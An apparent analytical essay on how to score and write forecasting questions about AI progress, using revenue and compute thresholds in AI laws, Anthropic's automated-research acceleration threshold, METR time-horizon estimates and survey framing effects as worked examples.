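Several AI laws have rules that apply only above a fixed amount of computing power or revenue. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). California's SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold.

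The largest companies don't need a forecast to know that the revenue thresholds apply to them. Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of October was about 160 times the $500 million threshold. A smaller developer might have revenue of $300 million and a median forecast of $400 million for next year. Neither the upward direction nor the point forecast below the threshold is enough for the company to decide whether to prepare.

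If preparing early costs a fifth as much as catching up later, the company should prepare when the chance of exceeding $500 million is above 20%. A lognormal forecast with a log spread of 0.3 puts that chance at 23%, so the company should prepare even though it will probably stay below the threshold. The Brier score at $500 million is the natural way to score this forecast.

Compute thresholds leave less to forecast, because developers choose how much computing power to use. But they still have to look ahead under the EU AI Act, which requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the Act's threshold or learning that it will.

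Companies' own thresholds often concern what AI can do, which is harder to measure. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that AI could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A forecaster can give a probability that AI will reach this threshold, but people could disagree about whether it had.

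Anthropic also suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding versions of some precautions. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) offers a way to score forecasts for such a system. It treats each threshold as a separate decision, keeps the relative penalty for misses and false alarms the same at every threshold, gives more weight to thresholds with more at stake, and adds up the penalties. Suppose a company has thresholds at speed-ups of 1.5, 2 and 3 times. If it prepares for a speed-up between 1.5 and 2 and the real figure is 3.2, it has missed two thresholds. The framework would penalize both misses, while a directional score would count the forecast as correct.

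### How much to buy

How much computing power to buy is a clear example of a decision about scale. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo attributes the change to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. Anthropic also had $895.4 billion of compute commitments. A forecast that demand will rise can't help a company choose between committing $500 billion and $900 billion.

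The buyer can answer the question with the cost-ratio rule by treating each extra unit of capacity as a separate decision. Suppose a unit costs 1 if the buyer reserves it early and k at short notice. Reserving early is cheaper on average when the chance of needing the unit is above 1/k. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the general link between cost ratios and percentiles. For example, someone with a cost ratio of 10% should act on the 90th percentile of the forecast.

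The kind of accuracy would matter a lot to a supplier that used Cotra's forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 to plan capacity for all three companies.

| Price at short notice, relative to reserving early | Reserve when the chance of need is above | Percentile to plan for | Revenue to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 80% | 20th | $60 billion |
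| 2 times | 50% | 50th | $110 billion |
| 5 times | 20% | 80th | $300 billion |

All three plans are based on the same forecast and allow for growth, but the largest is five times the smallest because the cost of a shortage differs between them. Absolute error is the right score when the buyer plans for the median. For other percentiles, the score should penalize overestimates and underestimates unequally. If many buyers with different shortage costs use the forecast, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) suits them all because it covers every percentile.

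Deciding how many evaluation staff are needed raises the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. Repeating it after every fixed amount of progress would require about twice the staff if the pace of progress doubled, but only a tenth more if the pace rose by a tenth.

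### Insurance against unlikely, severe outcomes

Some precautions are worth taking even against events that will almost certainly not happen. Sarma and colleagues compare planning for advanced AI with planning for a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which governments prepare for even if they think them unlikely. A precaution that costs 1% of the loss it would prevent is worth taking at any probability above 1%. A directional forecast records both 0.1% and 20% as "no", although the precaution is worth taking only at 20%.

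Scoring forecasts only on the direction of AI progress can hide how well they predict its speed. In a small 2025 pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold. This meant that "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

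The groups differed far more on four extreme events for society, such as global energy consumption halving or doubling within a year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. On the threefold acceleration, both groups' medians were below 50%, so both would become a "no" as directional calls. But at a cost ratio of 5%, both groups' forecasts justify preparing for the acceleration, while only the experts' forecasts justify preparing for the extreme events.

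The log score suits these decisions, but scorers rarely have enough outcomes to use it well. Even in weather forecasting, where new outcomes arrive every day, *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that models provided little value for several kinds of event at cost ratios below 1%. AI forecasters have far fewer outcomes, so a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that their tail probabilities are accurate.

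### A test suite that will run out

Suppose a laboratory's test suite can't measure time horizons above 160 hours, or four working weeks, and a replacement takes 9 months to build. The best models have a time horizon of 27 hours, as Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. Going from 27 hours to 160 takes 2.57 doublings (log₂(160/27)), so the models will reach the suite's limit in 2.57 times the doubling time.

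| Forecast doubling time | Time until the suite fails | Latest date to start a replacement | Horizon going up? | Doubling faster than every 7 months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9 months | Now | Yes | Yes |
| 6 months | 15 months | In 6 months | Yes | Yes |
| 7 months | 18 months | In 9 months | Yes | No |

All three forecasts show an increase, and two show a doubling time shorter than 7 months, but only the 3.6-month forecast means the laboratory must start now. If the laboratory learns only that the doubling time will be shorter than 7 months, it can't tell whether it has six months to spare or none.

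A better reference value comes from the decision itself. Suppose the laboratory can start now or wait for its next review in six months. If it waits, the new suite will be ready in 15 months. The old suite will fail before then, leaving a gap, if the doubling time is below 5.8 months (15/2.57). The useful question is therefore whether time horizons will double in less than 5.8 months.

The laboratory also needs to know how likely that is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance to a doubling time of 3.6 months, 45% to 6 months and 30% to 7 months. Starting now costs an extra $1 million, because the team knows less about which tasks to include, and a gap in testing would cost $5 million. The 25% chance of a gap is higher than the cost ratio of 20%, so the laboratory should start now.

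The forecaster's median doubling time of 6 months would have led to the wrong decision, because it suggests that the laboratory can just about wait. The 70% chance of doubling faster than every 7 months isn't enough to decide on either. It would still be 70% if the forecaster gave 5% to a doubling time of 3.6 months and 65% to 6 months, and then the laboratory should wait.

If the laboratory has misjudged the length of every task by the same factor, the suite still fails on the same date, but an error in the current horizon alone changes that date. If the best models are really at 54 hours, the suite has one fewer doubling left and would fail in less than 6 months at the fastest of the three rates, or in about 9 months at a 6-month doubling time. The laboratory would then need to start immediately under either forecast.

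### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether AI progress had crossed the threshold for automated research in its safety policy. Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

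Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain would be 81-fold. Anthropic compares progress with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

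If Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. These projects are costly, so it matters whether the pace of progress has doubled or increased by less.

All the published estimates show faster progress, but they differ on whether the pace had doubled. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2 and that Anthropic thought a higher figure plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

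In an eleven-week study of research at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

| Estimate | Speed-up | Faster than before? | At least double? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public August report | Below 2 | Yes | No |
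| METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97 | Yes | Just short |
| METR's main estimate, November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Yes | Unclear |
| METR, including other companies' models | 1.4 | Yes | No |
| METR's lowest and highest alternatives | 1.1 and 2.9 | Yes | No and yes |

On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The statement appeared in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors in its coming share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

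Others read the evidence differently. Four days earlier, Cotra (2026) had concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "no".

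### What a directional forecast would have told them

A forecast that progress would speed up would have been right, but Anthropic couldn't have used it to tell in advance whether it would meet the threshold of 2. A directional forecast was much more useful by November, when the speed-up was about 1.9. Any further increase of more than about 5% would then take it past the threshold, so predicting an increase was almost the same as predicting that Anthropic would cross it. If the speed-up had been 1.2, the same prediction would have been almost no help in determining whether Anthropic would cross the threshold.

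METR needed to estimate the size and cause of the speed-up, and a directional forecast gives neither. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt was right about the direction, but METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which would put AI's contribution at about 1.7 times, well above his range. Anyone who had used his numbers would have expected Anthropic to remain far from its threshold.

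The size of the speed-up also depends on whether it refers to researchers' productivity or overall progress. According to Anthropic, readers could have taken an earlier version of the policy to mean doubling productivity instead of doubling the rate of progress. In a simple model Cotra uses, researchers' work and the computing power for experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms, so doubling productivity makes algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast. If algorithms account for half of overall progress, as in Anthropic's example, overall progress speeds up by only about 20%. Doubling it would require researchers to be about nine times as productive.

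Under the cost-ratio rule, Anthropic seems to have been right not to wait for an estimate above 2. Treating METR's main estimate and interval as a probability distribution gives roughly a 40% chance that the pace of progress had already doubled. A company that acts only when its best estimate passes 2 behaves as if its cost ratio were about 50%. That seems too high for precautions against theft or sabotage of very powerful AI, because the possible loss is much greater than the cost of logging and testing.

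Companies also have a practical reason to act on forecasts. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, and that in the past it had identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. Faster research shows up in benchmark scores only once it has produced better models, so a company that waits for those scores may introduce its precautions after the work they were meant to protect.

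Nobody outside Anthropic can score its forecast properly, because the company didn't specify in the filing how much acceleration it expects, from which models or by when. METR had access to Anthropic's forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted them. METR reports that the redactions covered most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to protect information that could speed up other developers. The public may eventually learn whether the pace of progress doubled, but not whether Anthropic predicted this well or was simply cautious.

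### The case for direction

The argument for scoring AI forecasts mainly on direction has four premises:

- Policy mostly tightens or loosens, so officials need to know which way things are going.
- Nobody can predict the levels of AI quantities well.
- Direction survives poor measurement.
- Officials can use a direction more easily than a probability distribution.

Many routine policy decisions are mostly about whether to tighten or loosen a rule, but officials still have to choose how far to go and when. Duties under the legal thresholds and Anthropic's policy also begin at particular values, and a company couldn't tell from repeated correct "up" forecasts when it will reach them.

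Levels are hard to predict, as Greenblatt's forecast and the 2025 revenue forecast both show, but direction is easy to predict only when the reference value is far from the likely outcomes. For example, the invented distribution for 2025 revenue, with a median of $16 billion and a log spread of 0.5, gives a 99% chance of exceeding the starting value of $4.7 billion. The chance falls to 61% for the lower trend value of $14 billion and 37% for the higher one of $19 billion. The useful directional questions are hard because of the same uncertainty that makes the level hard to predict.

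Uncertainty about the level is a good reason not to rely on a single number, but a wide distribution can still guide action. The distribution here gives a 10% chance of revenue above $30 billion, which justifies a precaution with a cost ratio of 5%.

The strongest of the four premises is that poor measurements can still show the direction of change. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with the method, but all were above 1. Forecasts of when AI will match humans also moved earlier across several methods, though the dates varied enormously.

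But direction is robust only when the change is large compared with the error. Pretraining loss and the capability indexes gave conflicting evidence about whether progress sped up in 2026. Poor evidence can also mislead people about both direction and level. In May, METR (2026) judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Asking the same people only about direction would not have fixed either problem.

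A direction, such as "faster than we planned for", is easier to explain in a meeting than a CRPS. But Sarma and colleagues give a different reason for officials' neglect of forecasts, which is that forecasts often don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance, or that the chance is rising, still doesn't know whether a new rule would lower it.

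They recommend conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome under different policies or circumstances. METR's 2025 pilot included forecasts conditional on test results. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median for a threefold acceleration would rise from 8% to 18%, and the experts' from 20% to 20.5%. Both forecasts rise, but for a precaution with a cost ratio of 15%, the test result would change the decision only for someone who trusts the superforecasters, because someone who trusts the experts should already be acting.

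### Evidence on how people use forecasts

There is little direct evidence of how officials or laboratories use AI forecasts. Anthropic's policy and filings show that it bases some safety decisions on expected progress, but not how its managers use forecasts to make those decisions. There is even less evidence about officials, and most of it is general observations that they underuse forecasts.

The available public examples suggest that levels can be useful even without probabilities. *Notes* describes an exercise in which METR's researchers pretended to have AI with a time horizon of about 200 hours and worked through what they would do. Sarma and colleagues recommend reassessing plans when AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. An official couldn't use a forecast that automation will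 increase to determine when to expect AI to reach either threshold.

A simple experiment could test the claim that directions are easier to use. Researchers could give one group of officials a direction, a second a point forecast and a third a probability, then compare the quality of their decisions. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on AI policy, so the claim is still mostly a guess.

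### Where direction is enough

The case for scoring direction is strongest for plans that people review often and can adjust easily. A laboratory can adjust such a plan without ever needing a point forecast. Suppose it brings a deadline forward by a week whenever progress is faster than the plan assumes, and pushes it back by a week whenever progress is slower. If conditions are stable, the plan will settle near the median pace of progress, where both adjustments are equally likely. If being late is four times as bad as being early, the laboratory can make its forward steps four times as large as its backward ones, and the plan will settle near the 80th percentile.

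This method fails when the world changes faster than the plan can. Suppose the laboratory with the failing test suite assumes a 7-month doubling time and shortens that estimate by half a month at each quarterly review. If the true doubling time is 3.6 months, the laboratory will need seven reviews, or 21 months, to catch up. Every adjustment will be in the right direction, but the suite will have failed a year before the last one.

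## How to write forecasting questions about AI

The laboratory whose test suite was running out needed to know the probability that time horizons would double in less than 5.8 months. It could not have learned this from a survey on whether horizons will rise, however good the forecasters were. Several faults in the records of past forecasts also came from the questions. Some questions used an old starting value, some used a measure that changed before they resolved, and some were so easy that almost everyone could get them right without thinking.

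### Start from the decision

A question writer should first find out which decision depends on the answer, and then put the threshold where the best action changes. Anthropic's policy calls for extra precautions when the pace of AI progress doubles, so "Will METR's main estimate of the speed-up be at least 2?" is a better question than "Will progress at Anthropic speed up?" For a small developer preparing for New York's RAISE Act, the question should use a threshold of $500 million in revenue, regardless of what the company earned last year.

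The quantity must also be the one that matters for the decision, and it must be clear to respondents. The 2025 AI Digest survey was about annualised revenue, and Epoch AI read the 33 explanations that respondents gave for their forecasts. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to revenue over the whole year, and 22 did not clearly refer to either. The two measures differ widely for a fast-growing company. If revenue triples steadily over a year, the year's total is about 40% below the annualised figure for December. A one-line example in the question ("$1 billion in December counts as $12 billion") would have made the meaning clear.

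### Choose a reference value that could go either way

If the decision depends on direction, the question should use a reference value that the outcome could easily fall above or below. Organisers can try the question on a few forecasters first and adjust the value until most of their probabilities are between about 30% and 70%. But if the decision depends on a specific threshold, organisers should keep that threshold even if it is unlikely to be crossed, and score the probabilities. A balanced reference value is mainly useful for finding out which forecasters have directional skill.

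For AI, the natural choice is a trend, but forecasters can't judge "faster than the trend" until they know its formula, the last data it uses and its scale. For time horizons, one formula is:

reference value = 27 hours × 2^(d/D)

D is the doubling time in days, and d is the number of days since 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published the 27-hour figure. The table gives the result for 31 December 2027 (d = 406).

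| Doubling time | Trend it comes from | Growth per year | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 3.6-fold | 113 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 (Time Horizon 1.1) | 6.9-fold | 231 hours |
| 110 days | November 2026 report | 10-fold | 349 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024 (Time Horizon 1.1) | 17-fold | 638 hours |

Even rounding the doubling time changes the reference value. METR describes 196 days as 7 months, but a doubling time of exactly 7 months gives growth of 3.3-fold a year and a reference value of about 101 hours. The starting date matters more. If the 27-hour model came out two months before the report and the formula counted from its release, the 349 hours would become about 510.

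*METR Time Horizons*, written when METR switched to Time Horizon 1.1, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. It gave no formula for deciding what counts as a return to a slower pace, so the forecast would be hard to score if horizons grew fivefold in 2027, which is slower than the recent trends but faster than the long-run one.

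The question should also specify the scale in advance. The formula assumes a straight line on a log scale, but Fithian found that equal multiples aren't equally hard for AI, so anyone who loses has a reason to propose a different curve afterwards.

### Ask about several thresholds

A ladder is the same question asked at several thresholds. For example, an informal poll of METR staff produced average probabilities of 68% that the 50% time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Together, these imply a 39% chance of a result in between, where the 27-hour figure falls. If that figure stands, the Brier scores will be 0.10 and 0.08. Nearly everyone would have given close to 100% to "Will the time horizon rise?", so the answers would not have helped tell the forecasters apart.

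A full distribution gives the same information as a ladder with every possible threshold, so a scorer can score it on direction, level and probability. A ladder is easier for people who have never drawn a distribution, but the scorer can estimate the median from it only if it has at least one threshold on each side of the median.

Organisers should check that the answers are coherent while forecasters can still change them:

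- The chance of exceeding a threshold can't increase as the threshold rises.
- The ladder has to match the percentiles. Someone whose 75th percentile is 343 hours can't give 40% to more than 350.
- For a record, the chance of passing a threshold by 2028 can't be lower than the chance of passing it by 2027.

Incoherent answers worsen a forecaster's score whatever happens. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to a horizon above 160 hours and a 50% chance to one above 480. Changing both answers to 45% would improve the total Brier score in every case, lowering it from 0.41 to 0.405 if the horizon stays below 160, from 0.61 to 0.505 if it ends up between the two, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it passes 480.

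Group averages can be incoherent even when every individual is consistent. Twelve METR staff answered the 16-hour question but only ten answered the 32-hour one, so the two averages describe slightly different groups.

### Publish the scoring rules first

AI 2027's overall grade for 2025 ranged from 58% to 84% depending on how the graders averaged the predictions. Such a range can arise without any cheating, but a reader can't tell how much the result influenced the choice of average. Organisers should therefore publish the scoring rule, the baseline forecast and any weights on thresholds or topics before the first forecast is submitted.

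If people can revise their forecasts, the rules should also specify whether to score the last forecast or an average over time, because a forecast made the day before the deadline is much easier than one made a year ahead. If people can skip questions, as they could in the 2025 survey, a forecaster can get a better average score by answering only the easy ones. Comparing two forecasters only on questions they both answered fixes this.

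### Stale starting values

The AI Digest survey's baseline revenue figure was already out of date when the survey opened. According to Epoch AI, many respondents extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, so their answers carried over the error in the baseline.

The survey raised its starting score for SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% several weeks after opening, and some respondents reasoned from the lower number. A forecast of 88% means closing 73% of the gap to a perfect score if the starting score is 55%, but 58% if it is 71.7%, so two people who gave the same answer may have expected quite different amounts of progress.

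The public concern question had two starting values because the poll is monthly and noisy. The average was 0.38% over September to December 2024 and 0.45% over March to December. If forecasters had been asked whether concern would rise by half, the outcome of 0.625% would have meant "yes" from the first value and "no" from the second.

Question writers should date each component of a starting value. If a better figure appears while the question is open, the organisers can close and reopen the question, or at least record which figure each forecaster saw. Asking for expected growth as well as the final level takes each forecaster perhaps another minute, and helps the scorer tell whether an error came from the starting value or from the forecaster's view of AI.

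### When the measure changes version

METR's switch from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 could have reversed the answer to a forecasting question. Suppose someone had asked in August 2025, when GPT-5 had the longest horizon, whether the record would double by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon at the end of the year, and by METR's figures it was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the version 1.0 tasks but 1.5 times on the version 1.1 tasks. Comparing GPT-5's 1.0 figure with Opus 4.5's 1.1 figure would have given 2.3. A question about growth should therefore require both measurements to come from the same version.

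Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited how well the public record supports forecasts of this kind. The audit covers 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to 12 August 2026. To link two versions of a measure, Costa fits a straight line through the systems measured on both. On a log scale, a slope of 1 means the versions show the same proportional growth and differ only by a constant factor.

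Across seven systems measured on both Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1, each doubling on 1.0 corresponded on average to 1.206 doublings on 1.1 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). Eightfold growth on the old version (three doublings) therefore corresponds to about twelvefold growth on the new one (3.6 doublings), with an interval of 8.4-fold to 18-fold. Leaving out any one system gave estimates from 1.126 to 1.275 doublings, so no single system explains the result.

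The result of Costa's second comparison depends heavily on the scale. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to the MMLU exam benchmark, with different questions, more demanding reasoning and different answer options. For six systems with scores on both, the slope was 0.976 on the logit scale, 1.312 on the percentage scale and 1.984 on a log scale. Depending on the scale, a forecaster could reasonably conclude that progress was about the same on both tests or that it differed by about a factor of two.

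Seven shared systems are too few to link two versions of a benchmark precisely. Costa calculates that the METR comparison had an 80% chance of detecting that the slope differed from 1 only if the difference was at least about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take around 31 shared systems. An undetected 25% error would misplace the 160-hour threshold by a factor of about 1.6, because the error compounds over the 2.57 doublings from 27 hours to 160. Organisers who expect a new version should ask the benchmark's developers to test a range of weak and strong models on both versions.

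The analysis can change as well as the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A published 50% horizon of 200 hours could then be 130, below a 160-hour threshold. The question should name the success rate and the method of analysis.

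Questions about growth are safer than questions about levels, because doubling times were much more robust than horizons in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Growth rates also carry over better from one measure to another. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses different tasks and AI estimates of how long people would take, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, while METR's estimate was about 12. But its doubling time was 4.8 months, close to METR's 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023. If METR stopped publishing, WeirdML would be a tolerable substitute for questions about growth but not for questions about levels.

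A new version may also cover different abilities. METR's November update included work that requires judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A question about "AI time horizons" should specify whether such tasks count.

### Ceilings, missing results and annulled questions

In the 2025 survey, some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores that Epoch AI thinks were impossible. Each of the benchmark's seven tasks has an estimated maximum score, and the average of these maximums is 1.82. The survey's background notes included this information, but the respondents' explanations suggest they hadn't considered it. The maximum should appear next to the answer box.

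A benchmark's practical ceiling can be lower than its theoretical one. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified had been solved by at least one of the models it had run, and other analyses estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. Whether an AI reached a threshold of 95% would have depended more on flaws in the benchmark than on the AI's ability.

Other forecasts also depended on whether anyone would publish a result. Many respondents gave low forecasts for Cybench partly because they thought AI companies would keep quiet about high scores, since strong hacking abilities would attract scrutiny. Similarly, the RE-Bench outcome came from Gemini 3 Pro, but Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them. Question writers can ask separately whether a result will appear, or arrange for someone to run the test.

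METR warns that its published horizons aren't a complete record of the most capable models. When it updated its page in May 2026, it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It may also add a model some time after its release. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and METR added it on 4 February. A question about "the end of 2025" therefore needs to specify whether that date applies to the model's release or to the publication of its horizon. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations on 3 March, so the question also needs a date after which corrections don't count.

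Annulling a question when the measure fails distorts forecasts if failure is more likely for some outcomes than others. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a horizon above 480 hours, and a two-thirds chance that the tests will be too short to show it if it happens. On these estimates, the question has a 10% chance of resolving "yes", a 70% chance of resolving "no" and a 20% chance of being annulled. The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 12.5% rather than 30%.

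When a question's threshold is near the limit of a test, a fallback that produces an answer is better than annulling the question. When Planned Obsolescence reported METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval was 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. The METR staff poll applied only if METR was still reporting a similar measure.

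OpenAI removed its persuasion category, so the 2025 survey's question about it could not be resolved. The question would have remained resolvable if it had described an ability and named a panel to judge it in case OpenAI dropped its own rating, though this would have made the resolution somewhat subjective.

### How wording changes timelines

AI Impacts, which studies AI researchers' expectations, distinguishes two ways of asking when AI will reach a milestone. In the fixed-years framing, respondents give the probability that AI will reach it by a stated year. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they give the year by which the probability will reach a stated level. The two framings produce different timelines, although someone with a clear probability distribution in mind would give matching answers. Respondents probably take the numbers in the question as hints about what a sensible answer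 is.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the largest of these surveys, which had 2,778 respondents in October 2023. To limit the effect of framing, the researchers gave each version of the questions to a random half of the respondents. Each person gave three pairs, each consisting of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves.

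How the survey described the milestone mattered far more. It asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the second milestone shouldn't come later than the first. Yet in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median date for occupations was more than 60 years after the one for tasks, which surprised the researchers.

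AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations to get a 20% chance by 2048 and 50% by 2073. Changing the type of curve made little difference, so more careful mathematics can't fix a question that people understand in different ways. The combined date is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers, and the gap between those answers is worth reporting too.

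The answer format can matter even more for small probabilities. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike.

If a decision has its own date, the fixed-years framing is the natural choice. For example, a laboratory that needs three years to build an isolated network should ask for the probability that powerful AI arrives within three years. Otherwise, organisers can use both framings and publish the results separately.

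### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In its first LEAP survey, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Participants forecast what percentage of the panel would then choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress.

Critics objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, it can produce songs as good as a major record label's, and robots in some homes make coffee and load the dishwasher. Participants who expected less progress had no option that matched their view. Calling the scenario "slow" may also have suggested to participants that this much progress was the least they should expect.

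One of the survey's authors replied that "best match" covers progress slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one. More scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and LEAP had other questions for extreme outcomes. Some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened.

The reply shows that the options covered every outcome, but not that the answers would have been informative, because a forecaster who expected stagnation had to choose the same option as one who expected exactly the slow scenario. A fourth option, "slower than all of these", would have separated them and added only a few seconds to the survey for each participant. One person who otherwise defended the survey agreed that this option might have helped. The software part of the slow scenario looks modest now that leading models have a 27-hour time horizon, but question writers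 couldn't have counted on that in 2025.

The second objection was about reporting. The institute first wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, but those numbers were forecasts of how the panel would vote. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 60% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is a 60% chance that everyone will choose it and a 40% chance that nobody will. Both might answer 60%, although only the first expects the panel to be divided. The institute corrected its report and announcement to describe the figures as expected shares of the panel.

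Asking forecasters to predict a later panel vote lets organisers reward accuracy on matters that no statistic can settle. Organisers could ask for the probability that more than half of the panel will choose "rapid".

### A weak question, rewritten

"Will AI time horizons increase in 2027?" is a weak question because the answer is almost certainly "yes". A hypothetical laboratory could instead ask five questions about the longest 50% time horizon of any public model at the end of 2027. The times are rough guesses for someone who already follows AI progress.

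| Question | What it adds | Forecaster's time |
|---|---|---|
| What are your 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles? | Level, spread and the chance of passing any threshold | 15 minutes |
| Will it exceed 80 hours? | Whether to review how long AI agents may work unsupervised | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Will it exceed 160 hours? | Whether to replace the test suite | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Will it exceed 480 hours? | Whether to book outside evaluators before each release | 1 to 2 minutes |
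| Will it grow faster than a 110-day doubling time, and so exceed 349 hours? | Directional skill, on a question that could go either way | 2 to 3 minutes |

The 80-hour threshold draws on an argument in Planned Obsolescence that long projects break down into shorter pieces, so agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to make continued progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, and a 50% success rate is well short of "reliably", so the threshold is an early prompt for a review. The 160-hour threshold is the limit of the laboratory's tests, and 480 hours is about three months of full-time work.

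Suppose a forecaster's percentiles are 72, 117, 200, 343 and 558 hours, and the outcome is 300.

| Question | Forecast | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Median of 200 hours | 300 hours | Too low by a factor of 1.5 |
| Above 80 hours | 87% | Yes | Brier 0.017 |
| Above 160 hours | 61% | Yes | Brier 0.152 |
| Above 480 hours | 14% | No | Brier 0.020 |
| Faster than the trend | 24% | No | Hit; Brier 0.058 |
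| Original question | 99% | Yes | Brier 0.0001 |

The forecaster predicted the right direction but too low a level. The forecast was still useful to the laboratory, because a 61% chance is far above the 20% cost ratio for replacing the test suite. The original question would have produced a nearly perfect score without helping with any of the three decisions.

To save time, software can calculate the last four answers from the percentiles. If forecasters have a few more minutes, it is still worth asking for those answers separately, because any mismatch shows them which answers to reconsider. A laboratory with time for only one question should ask about the 160-hour threshold, while a researcher comparing forecasters should ask for the percentiles.

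The resolution clause could read as follows:

- The outcome is METR's highest central estimate, published by 31 March 2028, for a model released to the public by 31 December 2027. Later corrections don't count.
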